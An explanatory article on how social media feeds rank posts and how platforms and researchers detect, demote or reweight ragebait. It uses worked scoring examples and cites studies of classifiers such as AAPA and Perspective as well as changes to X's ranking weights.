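# Detecting and demoting deliberately inflammatory content in social media feeds

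## What ragebait is and how a feed orders posts

Ragebait is online content designed to make people angry, because angry people reply, share and keep watching. *The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait* (Oxford University Press, 2025) traces the term to a 2002 post on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, about how a driver reacts when another driver flashes their headlights to get past. Under Oxford's current definition, ragebait is "deliberately designed to elicit anger or outrage". It may frustrate, provoke or offend people, and the usual aim is to get more traffic or engagement. Engagement means the recorded actions on a post, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time.

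Some people post ragebait for money. In Stanford's *Why we can’t stop clicking on rage bait*, the communication scholar Angèle Christin observes that it is especially common among creators who live mainly on platform payments, such as TikTok's Creator Rewards Program. More views bring them more income, and an angry comment is worth as much to them as a kind one. Other people post ragebait for political reach. Both groups depend on the feed, the stream of posts that an app such as Facebook, X or TikTok shows its users, and on the ranking system that orders it.

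### Ragebait and its neighbours

Suppose a man films himself leaving a one-cent tip on a $200 restaurant bill and tells the camera that waiters should be grateful for it. He has no strong feelings about tipping, but he has posted forty videos like this one and makes his living from the comments they attract. This kind of video is ragebait. Many other posts about restaurants look similar but belong in other categories, though one post can fall into several.

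Hate speech is distinguished by its target. International law has no universal definition, but the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* uses a working definition that covers attacks on a person or group, and pejorative or discriminatory language about them, based on religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another identity factor. A post claiming that waiters of a certain nationality are born thieves is hate speech whether or not its author hopes for replies. The one-cent tipper insults an occupation, so the definition probably doesn't cover his post.

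Toxicity is a property of tone. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective is a free comment-scoring service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. "You can't even add up a bill, you moron", aimed at one stranger deep in a thread, is toxic but isn't ragebait. The tipper may be polite throughout, and he wants people to join the discussion and stay in it, which is nearly the reverse of the effect in Perspective's definition.

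A troll uses the same method as the tipper, but for fun. For example, a troll might join a pastry chefs' forum and insist all evening that ovens are a passing fad, because they find the exasperated answers funny. They would do the same on a site with no ranking system and no payments.

Clickbait works on curiosity, as in a headline like "What this waitress found under the plate left the whole kitchen speechless." Press Gazette's *Facebook shares publisher dos and don’ts to avoid content demotion* reports that Facebook advised publishers not to lure people into clicking by "creating misleading expectations". In the Stanford interview, Christin calls ragebait the "negative, vengeful cousin" of clickbait.

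Engagement bait explicitly asks for a reaction, as in "Comment TIP if you've ever worked a double shift." In December 2017, Facebook began showing such posts less. Silverman and Huang (2017) explained in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* that staff had first sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a detection model. Under the current rule, Meta, Facebook's owner, exempts appeals with a specific purpose, such as finding a missing person or raising money (*Engagement Bait*). Meta kept the rule in July 2025 when it dropped fourteen of its other guidelines on reduced distribution (*Content Distribution Guidelines*). Engagement bait is comparatively easy for a machine to detect because the request is in the text.

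Sincere anger is the hardest thing to distinguish from ragebait. A waitress might write that her manager kept the whole week's tips, name the restaurant and say she is furious. Her post may draw as many angry replies as the one-cent video, and faster, but she wrote it to get her money back.

### An effect and an intention

The waitress and the tipper have different intentions, and the definition of ragebait depends on that difference. Ragebait is content that is likely to anger readers and whose author intends to anger them to get attention. *From Detection to Characterization* (Qi, Ito and colleagues, 2026), a University of Tokyo study of Japanese posts on X (formerly Twitter), used both criteria in its labelling instructions. A language model had to assess whether each post appeared intended to anger, upset or provoke, and whether it was likely to elicit anger, disgust or strong discomfort.

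Only the effect leaves direct traces in a platform's own records, where the platform can count replies and measure their tone. Qi and colleagues used an emotion-detection model and found anger in about 27% of replies to posts they had classified as ragebait, compared with 4% of replies to other posts. Replies and quote posts (reposts with a comment added) also grew faster on the ragebait, while likes grew at almost the same pace on both kinds. Part of the gap in anger comes from the labels, which already took likely anger into account.

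No record shows why someone wrote a post. To judge the purpose, Christin asks who posted the item, what else that person shares, and what they stand to gain economically or politically. These are sensible questions, but the answers are circumstantial evidence. Qi and colleagues give the example of a post saying that people who call themselves neither right-wing nor left-wing are almost always right-wing, followed by "I wonder why." The language model and both human raters labelled it ragebait, but someone who believed the claim and did wonder why could have written the same words.

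### How a feed puts posts in order

Platforms guard the details of their ranking systems, but the general design is public. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it from company blogs, academic papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same stages across platforms.

**Gathering candidates.** Automated filters first remove material that breaks the rules. The system then collects posts the user might see. Facebook collects more than a thousand per person, according to Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* Most are new posts from friends, groups and pages. Others are posts the user has already seen that have since started a lively conversation among friends, so an argument can bring an old post back. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500. X also adds posts from accounts the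 user does not follow, which it finds by comparing posts with the user's past behaviour, according to the description it published with its code in May 2026.

For every remaining post, machine-learning models estimate the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. X lists fifteen such actions, including some unwelcome ones: marking a post "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it.

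**Adding up.** The system multiplies each probability by a scoring weight, a number that stands for how much the platform values that action, and sums the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the actions". Actions that signal disapproval carry negative weights. Ordering posts in this way is engagement-based ranking. The predictions come from data, but the weights are a choice, and companies revise them often. Twitter had already changed its file once soon after first publishing its code in 2023, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

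The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a given viewer will take each action, not counts of past actions, so a report by a stranger does not lower a post's score by a fixed amount. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's 2026 code, adds that rare actions need large weights to matter, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would otherwise barely change the sum.

**Final adjustments.** A last pass adjusts the order for variety, since the posts at the top of the list may be too similar. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of a single political story that fills the top because it causes outrage and therefore engagement. Facebook avoids showing several videos in a row. X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. According to the blogger, the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%.

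### Two posts and one weight

In this example, a platform has three weights, and a user might see either a calm explanation of how restaurants share tips or the one-cent video. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weight | Probability, calm post | Probability, provocative post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Report | −50 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| **Score** | | **0.14** | **0.29** |

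The calm post gets 0.10 from likes and 0.05 from replies, minus 0.01 for the risk of a report, for a score of 0.14. The provocative post gets only 0.04 from likes but 0.30 from replies, minus 0.05 for the higher risk of a report, for a score of 0.29. The feed ranks the provocative post first, although this user is two and a half times as likely to like the calm post and five times as likely to report the provocative one.

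If the weight on replies drops from 10 to 1 and nothing else changes, the calm post scores 0.095 and the provocative one 0.02, so their order reverses. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 4.

A reply of "you should be ashamed" adds as much to a post's score as "thank you", so a post gains from the replies it provokes whatever their tone. Real users do behave somewhat like the one in the table. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, which found that people were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with and that the algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's stated values. How much the formula favours provocation on a given platform depends on the platform's actual weights. By the same blogger's reading, X's weights are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report, which is the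 table's ten-to-one ratio of replies to likes with a much heavier penalty.

### Demotion, and how to judge a classifier

Changing a weight affects every post, but a platform can also remove or demote individual posts. A demoted post appears lower in feeds but stays on the site, where anyone who looks for it can still find it. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes several ways to demote a post. A platform can lower the post's score, or it can keep the post out of the candidate pool, so scrolling never reaches it. It can also apply either method only to certain users, for instance by age or region.

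In the worked example, the platform might subtract a penalty of 0.2 times the probability that a post is ragebait. If a detection model estimates that probability at 0.8 for the one-cent video and 0.02 for the calm post, their scores become 0.13 and 0.136, and the calm post ranks slightly higher. The tipper would have trouble finding out that the video had been demoted. An author can see that a post has been deleted, but, as Gillespie points out, there is no "normal" reach to compare with a demoted post's reach.

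The detection model is a classifier, which gives a post a label or a probability that the label applies. Engineers typically train it on posts that human raters have judged, and it then predicts how raters would judge millions more. The platform must also choose one or more thresholds, the probabilities at which it acts. According to Gillespie, Facebook seems to remove posts that score very high on its rule-breaking classifiers and demote those that score a little lower. Meta says in *Types of Content We Demote* that the strength of a demotion may also vary with how confident its systems are.

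Base rate, precision and recall describe how well a classifier does. Suppose 400 of 10,000 posts are ragebait. The base rate, the share of all posts that are ragebait, is 4%, about what Qi and colleagues found in a random sample of Japanese posts that had drawn some attention. The classifier flags 500 posts, and 300 of them are ragebait. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are ragebait, is 60%. Its recall, the share of ragebait posts that it flags, is 300 out of 400, or 75%. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 100 missed posts but wrongly flag more people like the waitress, and raising it would do the opposite.

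Precision depends heavily on the base rate of ragebait. This classifier wrongly flags 200 of 9,600 innocent posts, about 2%. On a test set that is half ragebait, the same error rates would give a precision of 97%. Researchers often use balanced test sets because ragebait is scarce in a random sample, but precision on such a set is a poor guide to how many innocent posts the same model would demote in a live feed.

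To test whether demotion does any good, researchers need a measure of hostility. Many use affective polarization, which is how much more people dislike the opposing party's supporters than their own. They often measure it on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own side 80 and the other side 20 has a gap of 60 points. An experimenter can alter people's feeds and see whether the gap changes.

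### Four views

People who want less ragebait in feeds disagree about how to reduce it. Some would train classifiers to recognise posts like the one-cent video and demote them. Others would change how the feed scores posts in general, for example by cutting the weight on replies or by giving weight to what users say they want to see. A third group would give readers controls to choose how much provocation they see. Sceptics think that hostility online comes mainly from people and their politics, and expect reordering the feed to change little.

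## The case for detecting inflammatory posts and demoting them

Many attempts to make feeds less divisive have changed whose posts people see or in what order, for example by showing more from the other party, less from their own side, or the newest posts first. Seeing more of the other party's posts made people less hostile in one experiment and more hostile in another. Large trials on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election found no effect on polarization from a chronological feed or from reducing content from like-minded sources. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) regard such changes as too diffuse. They think the content of the posts matters most, so a feed that promotes demagoguery should polarize people more than one that promotes real political argument. They therefore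 favor finding the harmful posts and ranking them lower. When they did this to volunteers' feeds on X, feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on the 100-point feeling thermometer.

Those posts are hard to find because a platform's usual records don't identify them. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* that clicks and likes alone may not reveal partisan animosity. Identifying it requires reading the post, which until recently only people could do. Large language models can now label posts while a page loads. Jia and colleagues argue that this is possible partly because social scientists have long written precise definitions and coding rules so that different people would apply them in the same way, and a model can follow the same rules.

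Jia and colleagues argue that feeds already encode values, mostly implicit ones that centre on what holds an individual user's attention. This is their reply to the objection that a platform has no business deciding which political posts are bad for people. A classifier for antidemocratic attitudes would at least have its values written down, where others can dispute and adjust them. I think that's a good answer to anyone who believes the present feed is neutral, but it leaves open who should choose the values. Jia and colleagues themselves want a wider set than the one they tested, perhaps with public participation.

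Demotion, which leaves a post on the site, also looks milder than the alternatives. Jia and colleagues built a mock feed of real political posts from Facebook and compared moving the worst ones to the bottom, blurring them behind a warning, and replacing them with more democratic posts. Participants who saw the reordered feed didn't perceive a greater threat to free speech. But they were reading strangers' posts, and people whose own posts had been demoted might have answered differently.

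### Turning a concept into a score

Jia and colleagues started from antidemocratic attitudes, which are a construct, the social scientist's term for something that can't be measured directly, such as distrust. Political scientists measure these attitudes in people with survey questions on eight subjects. To adapt the measure to posts, the team asked how much each post would promote those attitudes in its readers.

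Next came the labelling instructions. For partisan animosity, raters looked for two things: name-calling aimed at a party, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither got a 1, a post with one of them got a 2, and a post with both got a 3. "The clowns in the other party voted no again" would probably get a 2. It would get a 3 if it went on to say that they were dragging the whole country into the grave. Two of the researchers rated 405 posts on all eight scales and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895. (This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce.)

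The wording of a classifier's instructions determines what it detects, and those instructions can easily leave out intention. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, X and Reddit. The builders of one system wanted to avoid recommending "outrage-bait", or posts "designed primarily to provoke emotional reactions". However, their prompt for the language model GPT-4o asked whether a post was inflammatory or antagonistic, or provoked outrage, resentment or strong negative emotion. It didn't ask whether the post was designed to provoke, so the system could also flag a sincere complaint, such as a waitress naming the restaurant that kept her tips.

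Labels are harder to collect when the concept is vaguer. In *Annotator in the Loop*, a project with Google's Jigsaw unit, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) sought ratings of news-site comments for qualities such as moral outrage and curiosity. In a first pilot with anonymous crowd workers, agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.09 to 0.25, which is close to chance. The team rewrote the definitions, hired raters through an agency, trained them in three 90-minute sessions, and met them weekly to debate difficult comments. Agreement on moral outrage reached 0.53, compared with 0.30 in an earlier dataset from ordinary crowd work, and agreement on curiosity reached 0.63, compared with 0.19.

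That is a real improvement, but the raters still disagreed often. None placed themselves at the political centre or to the right of it, and one said it was very difficult to stay unbiased about far-right politics. A model trained on their labels learns to predict how these particular raters would judge a comment. They were also told to take the author's point of view, but they had little context for doing so because they saw each comment without the ones before and after it.

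Once they have labelled posts, engineers can train a small model, or they can put the labelling instructions into a prompt and have a large language model apply them without any training examples. Jia and colleagues used the prompt method with GPT-4. They revised their prompts on 205 of the posts and kept the other 200 for the final test, in which the model's total scores correlated with the human ones at 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. According to a 2024 TIME article excerpted on the blog beSpacific, detecting even simple forms of toxicity used to take millions of labelled examples.

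The remaining steps are to choose a threshold and connect the score to the feed. The outrage-bait filter uses a threshold of 0.66, which its builders chose by looking at posts with different scores and deciding which they would be willing to show.

### The AAPA classifier

Piccardi and colleagues used the same eight-part construct on live feeds, under the name antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, or AAPA. The eight factors are:

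1. partisan animosity, or dislike of the other party's supporters
2. support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that favour the opponent
3. support for partisan violence, which includes threats and online harassment
4. support for undemocratic candidates on one's own side
5. opposition to cooperation between the parties
6. distrust of people in general
7. social distance, or reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
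8. biased evaluation of politicized facts, meaning scepticism towards facts that favour the other side

The researchers had no access to X's ranking system, so they wrote a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before it reached the volunteer's screen. They first picked out the political posts with RoBERTa, a small model they had trained on 45,000 posts labelled by GPT-4. Their definition of political was broad and included social issues and current events as well as politicians. This step took about half a second and meant that the larger model didn't have to score non-political posts.

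The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they chose for its speed, one yes-or-no question about each factor. Each request covered up to ten posts, so ten political posts took eight requests instead of eighty. Every yes added a point, for a score from 0 to 8, and a post with at least four points counted as AAPA. If an answer took longer than eight seconds, the system treated the factor as absent, which made the post less likely to count as AAPA. The process delayed the first opening of the feed by about three seconds. Before the researchers changed the feeds, about a third of the political posts that participants saw counted as AAPA, or roughly a tenth of all the posts they saw. The participants all had at least some politics in their feeds, and the study took place in the summer before a presidential election.

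The threshold of four out of eight factors is less strict than it sounds because the factors aren't independent. Animosity, distrust, social distance and biased evaluation tend to appear in the same posts, so a post can reach the threshold through contempt and one-sidedness without mentioning violence or elections. The question on biased evaluation is especially broad, since its explanation covers posts that discuss a controversial issue "with a certain political stance", as most political opinions do. An ordinary opinion piece might score one point on that question and none on the others, so the threshold protects it.

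AAPA overlaps with ragebait but is a different category. The one-cent video would score at or near zero because it takes no side between parties, while a post by someone who sincerely despises the other party scores as high as one by someone who fakes it for money. Supporters of this approach can accept that, because they want to reduce harm to the reader, whatever the author intended. But success with AAPA is evidence about demoting hostile political posts, and only indirectly about demoting ragebait.

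### Perspective, from toxicity to moral outrage

Jigsaw came to the same idea from comment moderation. When it launched Perspective in February 2017, it was testing the service with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Perspective scored comments by their similarity to ones people had called toxic. Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

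A toxicity score detects insults but misses contempt expressed politely. Jigsaw has since added scores for more than a dozen other attributes. The desirable ones include curiosity, which means trying to understand another person or idea better, and compassion, which means showing concern for someone's feelings. The undesirable ones include alienation, which covers language that treats people as inferior or as outsiders, and moral outrage, which means anger or disgust at those who seem to violate the author's ethical standards. Jigsaw produces these scores with a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model that it adapted using human ratings of online comments, including the 11,973 that Schmer-Galunder and colleagues had collected.

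The definition of moral outrage fits the waitress but not the tipper, who is cheerful and leaves the outrage to other people. A classifier for moral outrage would flag many of the replies to his video but perhaps not the video. The video might not even be passed to the classifier. Stray and colleagues, who used these attributes in two of their five systems, had to leave photos and videos without captions in place because their classifiers worked on text.

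An attribute can also end up measuring the wrong thing after training. Stray and colleagues dropped "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length.

Everyone who built on Perspective will lose it when it shuts down at the end of 2026. On the Perspective API site, Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. It names no successor and offers no help with migration, though it says Perspective has inspired other tools. In practice, the replacement seems to be a general language model with a prompt, which is the advice on the support board of Discourse, a maker of forum software. One user there was already disabling the Perspective plugin.

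Many researchers also used Perspective to measure toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) criticises the field's dependence on one proprietary tool that used a single company's definition of toxicity and changed without version numbers. With a language model, researchers can write their own definition, but if they rent the model from a company, they still depend on that company to keep it available and unchanged.

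### Three ways to lower a post

The simplest method is to push every flagged post down the feed. Piccardi and colleagues moved each AAPA post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in fifth place would drop 200 places with a score of 4 and 400 with a score of 8. Volunteers could still reach demoted posts by scrolling, but they were unlikely to see most of them, since the median participant saw only 94 posts in a day. Exposure to AAPA posts fell by 91% compared with the control group. Volunteers could find the posts more easily in the chronological feed, which the extension did not change.

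A second method is to subtract a penalty. One of the systems in Stray and colleagues' experiment ordered posts by this formula:

score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

Here "bridging" is the average of six desirable attributes, including curiosity, compassion and personal story. "Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and "toxicity" covers attributes such as insults and threats. After averaging, moral outrage has a weight of −1/18 and personal story a weight of +1/6. If the waitress's post scored the maximum on both and zero on everything else, it would score +0.11 and rank above a post with none of these attributes. Counting good attributes as well as bad ones therefore gives some protection to angry people who have a personal story to tell.

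A platform could also multiply. If p is the classifier's probability that a post is ragebait and d is the strength of the demotion, from 0 to 1, the new score is

new score = old score × (1 − d × p)

In the earlier example, the one-cent video scored 0.29 and the calm explanation of tip-sharing scored 0.14. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.7, the video keeps 44% of its score and falls to about 0.13. The calm post, with p = 0.02, keeps nearly all of its score and ranks first. The two would tie at d of about 0.65, so a slightly weaker demotion would leave the video on top.

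The table adds the waitress's complaint, with an invented score of 0.25 and a classifier that is unsure about it.

| | Old score | p | Push down if p is over 0.5 | Subtract 0.2 × p | Multiply by (1 − 0.7 × p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm explanation | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Waitress's complaint | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| One-cent video | 0.29 | 0.8 | bottom of feed | 0.13 | 0.13 |

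With a threshold, the waitress's post loses no reach, but if the platform lowered the threshold to 0.3, her post would join the tipper's at the bottom. The other two methods adjust the penalty to reflect the classifier's uncertainty, so her post loses some reach under both but still ranks first.

Subtraction and multiplication have similar effects in the table because the scores are similar. If the video were so provocative to a certain user that it scored 1.5, subtraction would leave it at 1.34 and multiplication would cut it to 0.66. Multiplication therefore works better against the posts that gain most from engagement. But predicted reports carry negative weights, so a post can score below zero, and multiplication would then promote it. Multiplying −0.10 by 0.44, for example, raises the score to −0.044. A platform would have to treat such posts separately.

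### Facebook and the borderline

In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for graduated demotion in a "blueprint" for governing content, which the technology site Packt Hub reported on. He said that if a platform doesn't intervene, people engage disproportionately with provocative material, and engagement rises as a post approaches the limit of what the rules allow. He argued that stricter rules wouldn't help, because engagement would rise in the same way near the new limit. He proposed demoting posts more heavily the closer they come to the limit, until being provocative reduces a post's reach overall.

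For this to work, the penalty has to rise steeply across the whole range. Suppose a bland post scores 0.10, a post halfway to the limit 0.20 and a post right at the limit 0.30. If the platform uses the multiplication formula with d = 0.7 and replaces p with closeness to the limit, from 0 to 1, the scores become 0.10, 0.13 and 0.09. The most extreme post now scores lowest, but the moderately provocative one scores highest.

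Ragebait also differs from what Zuckerberg calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking a rule, such as a post just short of hate speech. A post showing a man leaving a one-cent tip on a $200 bill is nowhere near breaking a rule, so a classifier for borderline content would have no basis for flagging it.

Facebook made demoting borderline content one of its published guidelines. Meta removed that guideline in October 2023, saying it now took a personalized approach to ranking such content. Zuckerberg had proposed a curve that would apply to everybody's posts, but under a personalized system, the same post may rank low in one person's feed and stay near the top for someone who keeps replying to similar posts.

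## The case for changing what the feed rewards

Using a classifier to detect ragebait requires guessing why someone posted a video. Supporters of changing what the feed rewards want to make that guess unnecessary. The man with the one-cent tip keeps filming because replies get his videos shown to strangers. If replies stopped doing that, he would have less reason to make another, and the platform wouldn't have to judge his motives.

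Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of internal documents, told a US Senate subcommittee that October that platforms have limited control over what users post but complete control over their algorithms. She wanted Congress to make them legally responsible for how they rank posts. She also distrusted safety systems that have to understand each language separately, because Facebook had put most of its effort into English. Ravi Iyer, a psychologist who worked on these problems at Facebook, argued in a 2022 essay, *Content Moderation Is a Dead End*, that platforms should change the design that rewards divisive content, because much of that content, such as fearmongering about another group, breaks no rule that a company could write down and enforce.

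The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, turned similar ideas into recommendations in its 2025 report *Better Feeds*. The report recommends that platforms disclose the weights in their ranking systems and rank for "long-term user value", roughly what people would want on reflection. It also recommends that platforms exempt some users from ranking changes for long periods, so that they can measure the effects of those changes by comparing these users with the rest.

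The weight a feed gives to replies is the same whatever a post's language or politics. Politicians will also find it harder to attack a change in weights as censorship than the demotion of a particular post. But the weights multiply predictions from models trained on past behaviour, and these models probably work less well in languages with few users. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and cutting the weight on replies reduces the reach of people who like to argue, including those who argue well.

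### New weights for old actions

Facebook has tried changing how much its feed rewards anger. In 2017 it began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It later lowered the angry face's weight in steps, reaching zero in September 2020, according to The Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Its data scientists then found that users were seeing less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Facebook got that result without judging individual posts, though none of the three categories is ragebait.

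X is the best platform for studying re-weighting because it publishes its numbers, but many guides repeat figures from 2023 as if they were current. Twitter first released ranking code in March 2023. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics explained in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that key parameters were missing and that the most useful numbers came from an accompanying readme file. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by teaching the system what they didn't want.

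In January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish a new version of the code and update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The published code showed which actions counted. A walk-through, codepointer's *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, lists 18 predicted probabilities and one other metric, with negative weights on the last four. However, the values of the weights seemed to be missing, as Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* pointed out, so readers couldn't tell how much each action counted. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026) reproduces figures that some users circulated that month, including 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report, and notes that they seem to describe the 2023 system.

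Another claim at the time was that Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, determined the whole ranking without hand-written rules, which would have left little to re-weight. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had also assumed that the hand-tuned sum was gone, but found that the May 2026 release still used one, with 22 weighted actions.

Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") that X added its working weights on 13 August 2026. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that no outsider can check whether X runs the published code. They're right, and the doubt applies to every figure from that code.

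| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for all three together | −43 |
| Mute | | −59 |
| Block | | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights are best compared within a column, because X also changed the other terms in the sum. In 2023 the weight on a reply was 27 times the weight on a like, and by August 2026 it was ten times. The large negative weights, which Social Media Today also lists, multiply small probabilities. In August, a 1% chance that a viewer would press "not interested" cancelled out an 8.6% chance of a reply. The penalties therefore restrain ragebait only when the people it annoys use the buttons. If someone types "you should be ashamed" and scrolls on, that reply can raise the model's estimate of how likely they are to reply to other posts.

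X increased the penalty for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.5 in late September, −52.3 in mid-October and −55.7 at the start of December. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

The August code also handles posts whose predicted negatives outweigh their positives. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X compresses their scores into a narrow band just above zero and preserves their order. This prevents later multiplications, such as the 0.75 that X applies to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, from promoting a bad post by bringing a negative score closer to zero.

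### The boost for friends' posts

In July 2026, X changed how it treats predicted replies to posts by mutuals (people who follow each other). Moon (2026) reported the announcement in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, called it a small tweak. He said the algorithm had lacked data on mutuals, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt "like a battleground" full of strangers. Notes on the May release in a copy of X's repository already list mutual-follow scores among the data the system fetched for each post, so the July change was probably in how the ranking score used them.

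Bier made a much larger claim on 18 August, after leaving the job, in response to the Stanford study of 715 users. Bier wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, and that the "reply predictor" was the largest contributor. According to Bier, X therefore gave the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

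X's code doesn't quite match the description. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* interprets the code as adding 15 to the normal reply weight of 5 when a mutual writes an original post, which makes the weight 20, or four times normal. The increase applies only to the reply term.

An example with invented probabilities shows what the boost can and can't do. The scores include only the August weights for likes, replies and reports, and the 0.75 multiplier on the stranger's post.

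| | Like | Reply | Report | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Stranger's one-cent video | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Friend's political rant | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 0.27 | 1.17 |

The photo overtakes the video, which is what Bier wanted. But the video's score hasn't changed, so it still appears if the viewer's friends haven't posted enough to fill the feed. The friend's rant gains the most, because the boost multiplies the chance of a reply and people reply to rants. X has made it less rewarding to provoke strangers and more rewarding to provoke friends. That may well be an improvement, since people are probably more careful with friends, but it doesn't remove the incentive to provoke.

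Bier gave no data for the order-of-magnitude cut. The post didn't define ragebait, explain how X had counted it, or name a comparison group. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) comments, "My feed suggests otherwise." The nearest thing to public data is a count in *Twitter Thoughts For You*. Accounts that its author follows supplied 37% of the first 300 items in the feed after the change, up from 27% in April. Other users quoted there also noticed more posts from friends, and one put the share at 90%.

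These reports suggest that the boost changed what people saw, but none measures ragebait. In the one feed with a count before and after, the share of posts from strangers fell from 73% to 63%, a drop of about one-seventh. For ragebait to fall by nine-tenths, nearly all of it would have had to be among the posts that disappeared. Without figures from X, Bier's claim remains an assertion by someone who had been responsible for the product.

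### When replies stop counting

The boost leaves the normal reply weight on a stranger's post, but in late 2026 X built a way to remove that weight from selected posts. On 19 November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Grok assigns them during X's spam checks, regardless of account size. The labels were inactive at first, but by early December the code checked the top 200 candidate posts for them whenever it built a feed. According to X, predicted replies to a post with the reply label don't count towards its rank. The other labels do the same for shares and clicks, and a post with the reply label also gets the clicks label.

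One final switch is missing from the public code, so nobody outside X can confirm that the labels already affect rankings. They probably do, since looking up 200 labels for every feed would serve little purpose otherwise.

If the one-cent video in the table were labelled as engagement bait, its predicted replies would no longer count, and it would score below zero and drop into the band reserved for bad posts. But it might never get the label. "Comment TIP if you've ever worked a double shift" is plainly a request for replies, while the tipper requests nothing and just behaves in a way that few people can resist correcting. The video will get the label only if X uses Grok to infer its purpose, which would again mean guessing at motives.

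The labels also weaken the claim that changing incentives requires no judgment of content, because a classifier decides which posts lose their reward. It can be wrong about a particular person's post, perhaps more often in some languages than in others. Unlike ordinary demotion, this penalty leaves a post its credit for likes, so a post that people both reply to and like can still do well. X combines classifiers and weights elsewhere too. Once it has labelled a post as an insult aimed at someone, the post can no longer reach the main feed of people who don't follow its author. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July X also began using Grok to exclude engagement-soliciting accounts from revenue sharing.

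With the August release, X announced a tool that lets anyone who has posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing any labels on their account or posts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot.

X has also written a rule that needs no classifier, but hasn't switched it on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity", and seems to assume that people like posts that please them and repost ones that alarm them. A platform can compute such a ratio without analyzing the text, so it works in any language. But a flood warning would also get many reposts and few likes, as would the waitress's complaint about her stolen tips if her colleagues reposted it.

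### Asking people what they want

Even with different weights, the platform still infers what people value from what they do. It could also ask them, as in survey-based ranking, which adds users' stated preferences about what they want to see to the score.

YouTube has for years asked viewers whether they value what they watch. Goodrow (2021) explains in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* that the company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few viewers respond, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would have answered. It holds back some of the answers to check the predictions.

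In a feed, the formula becomes:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability) + s × predicted answer

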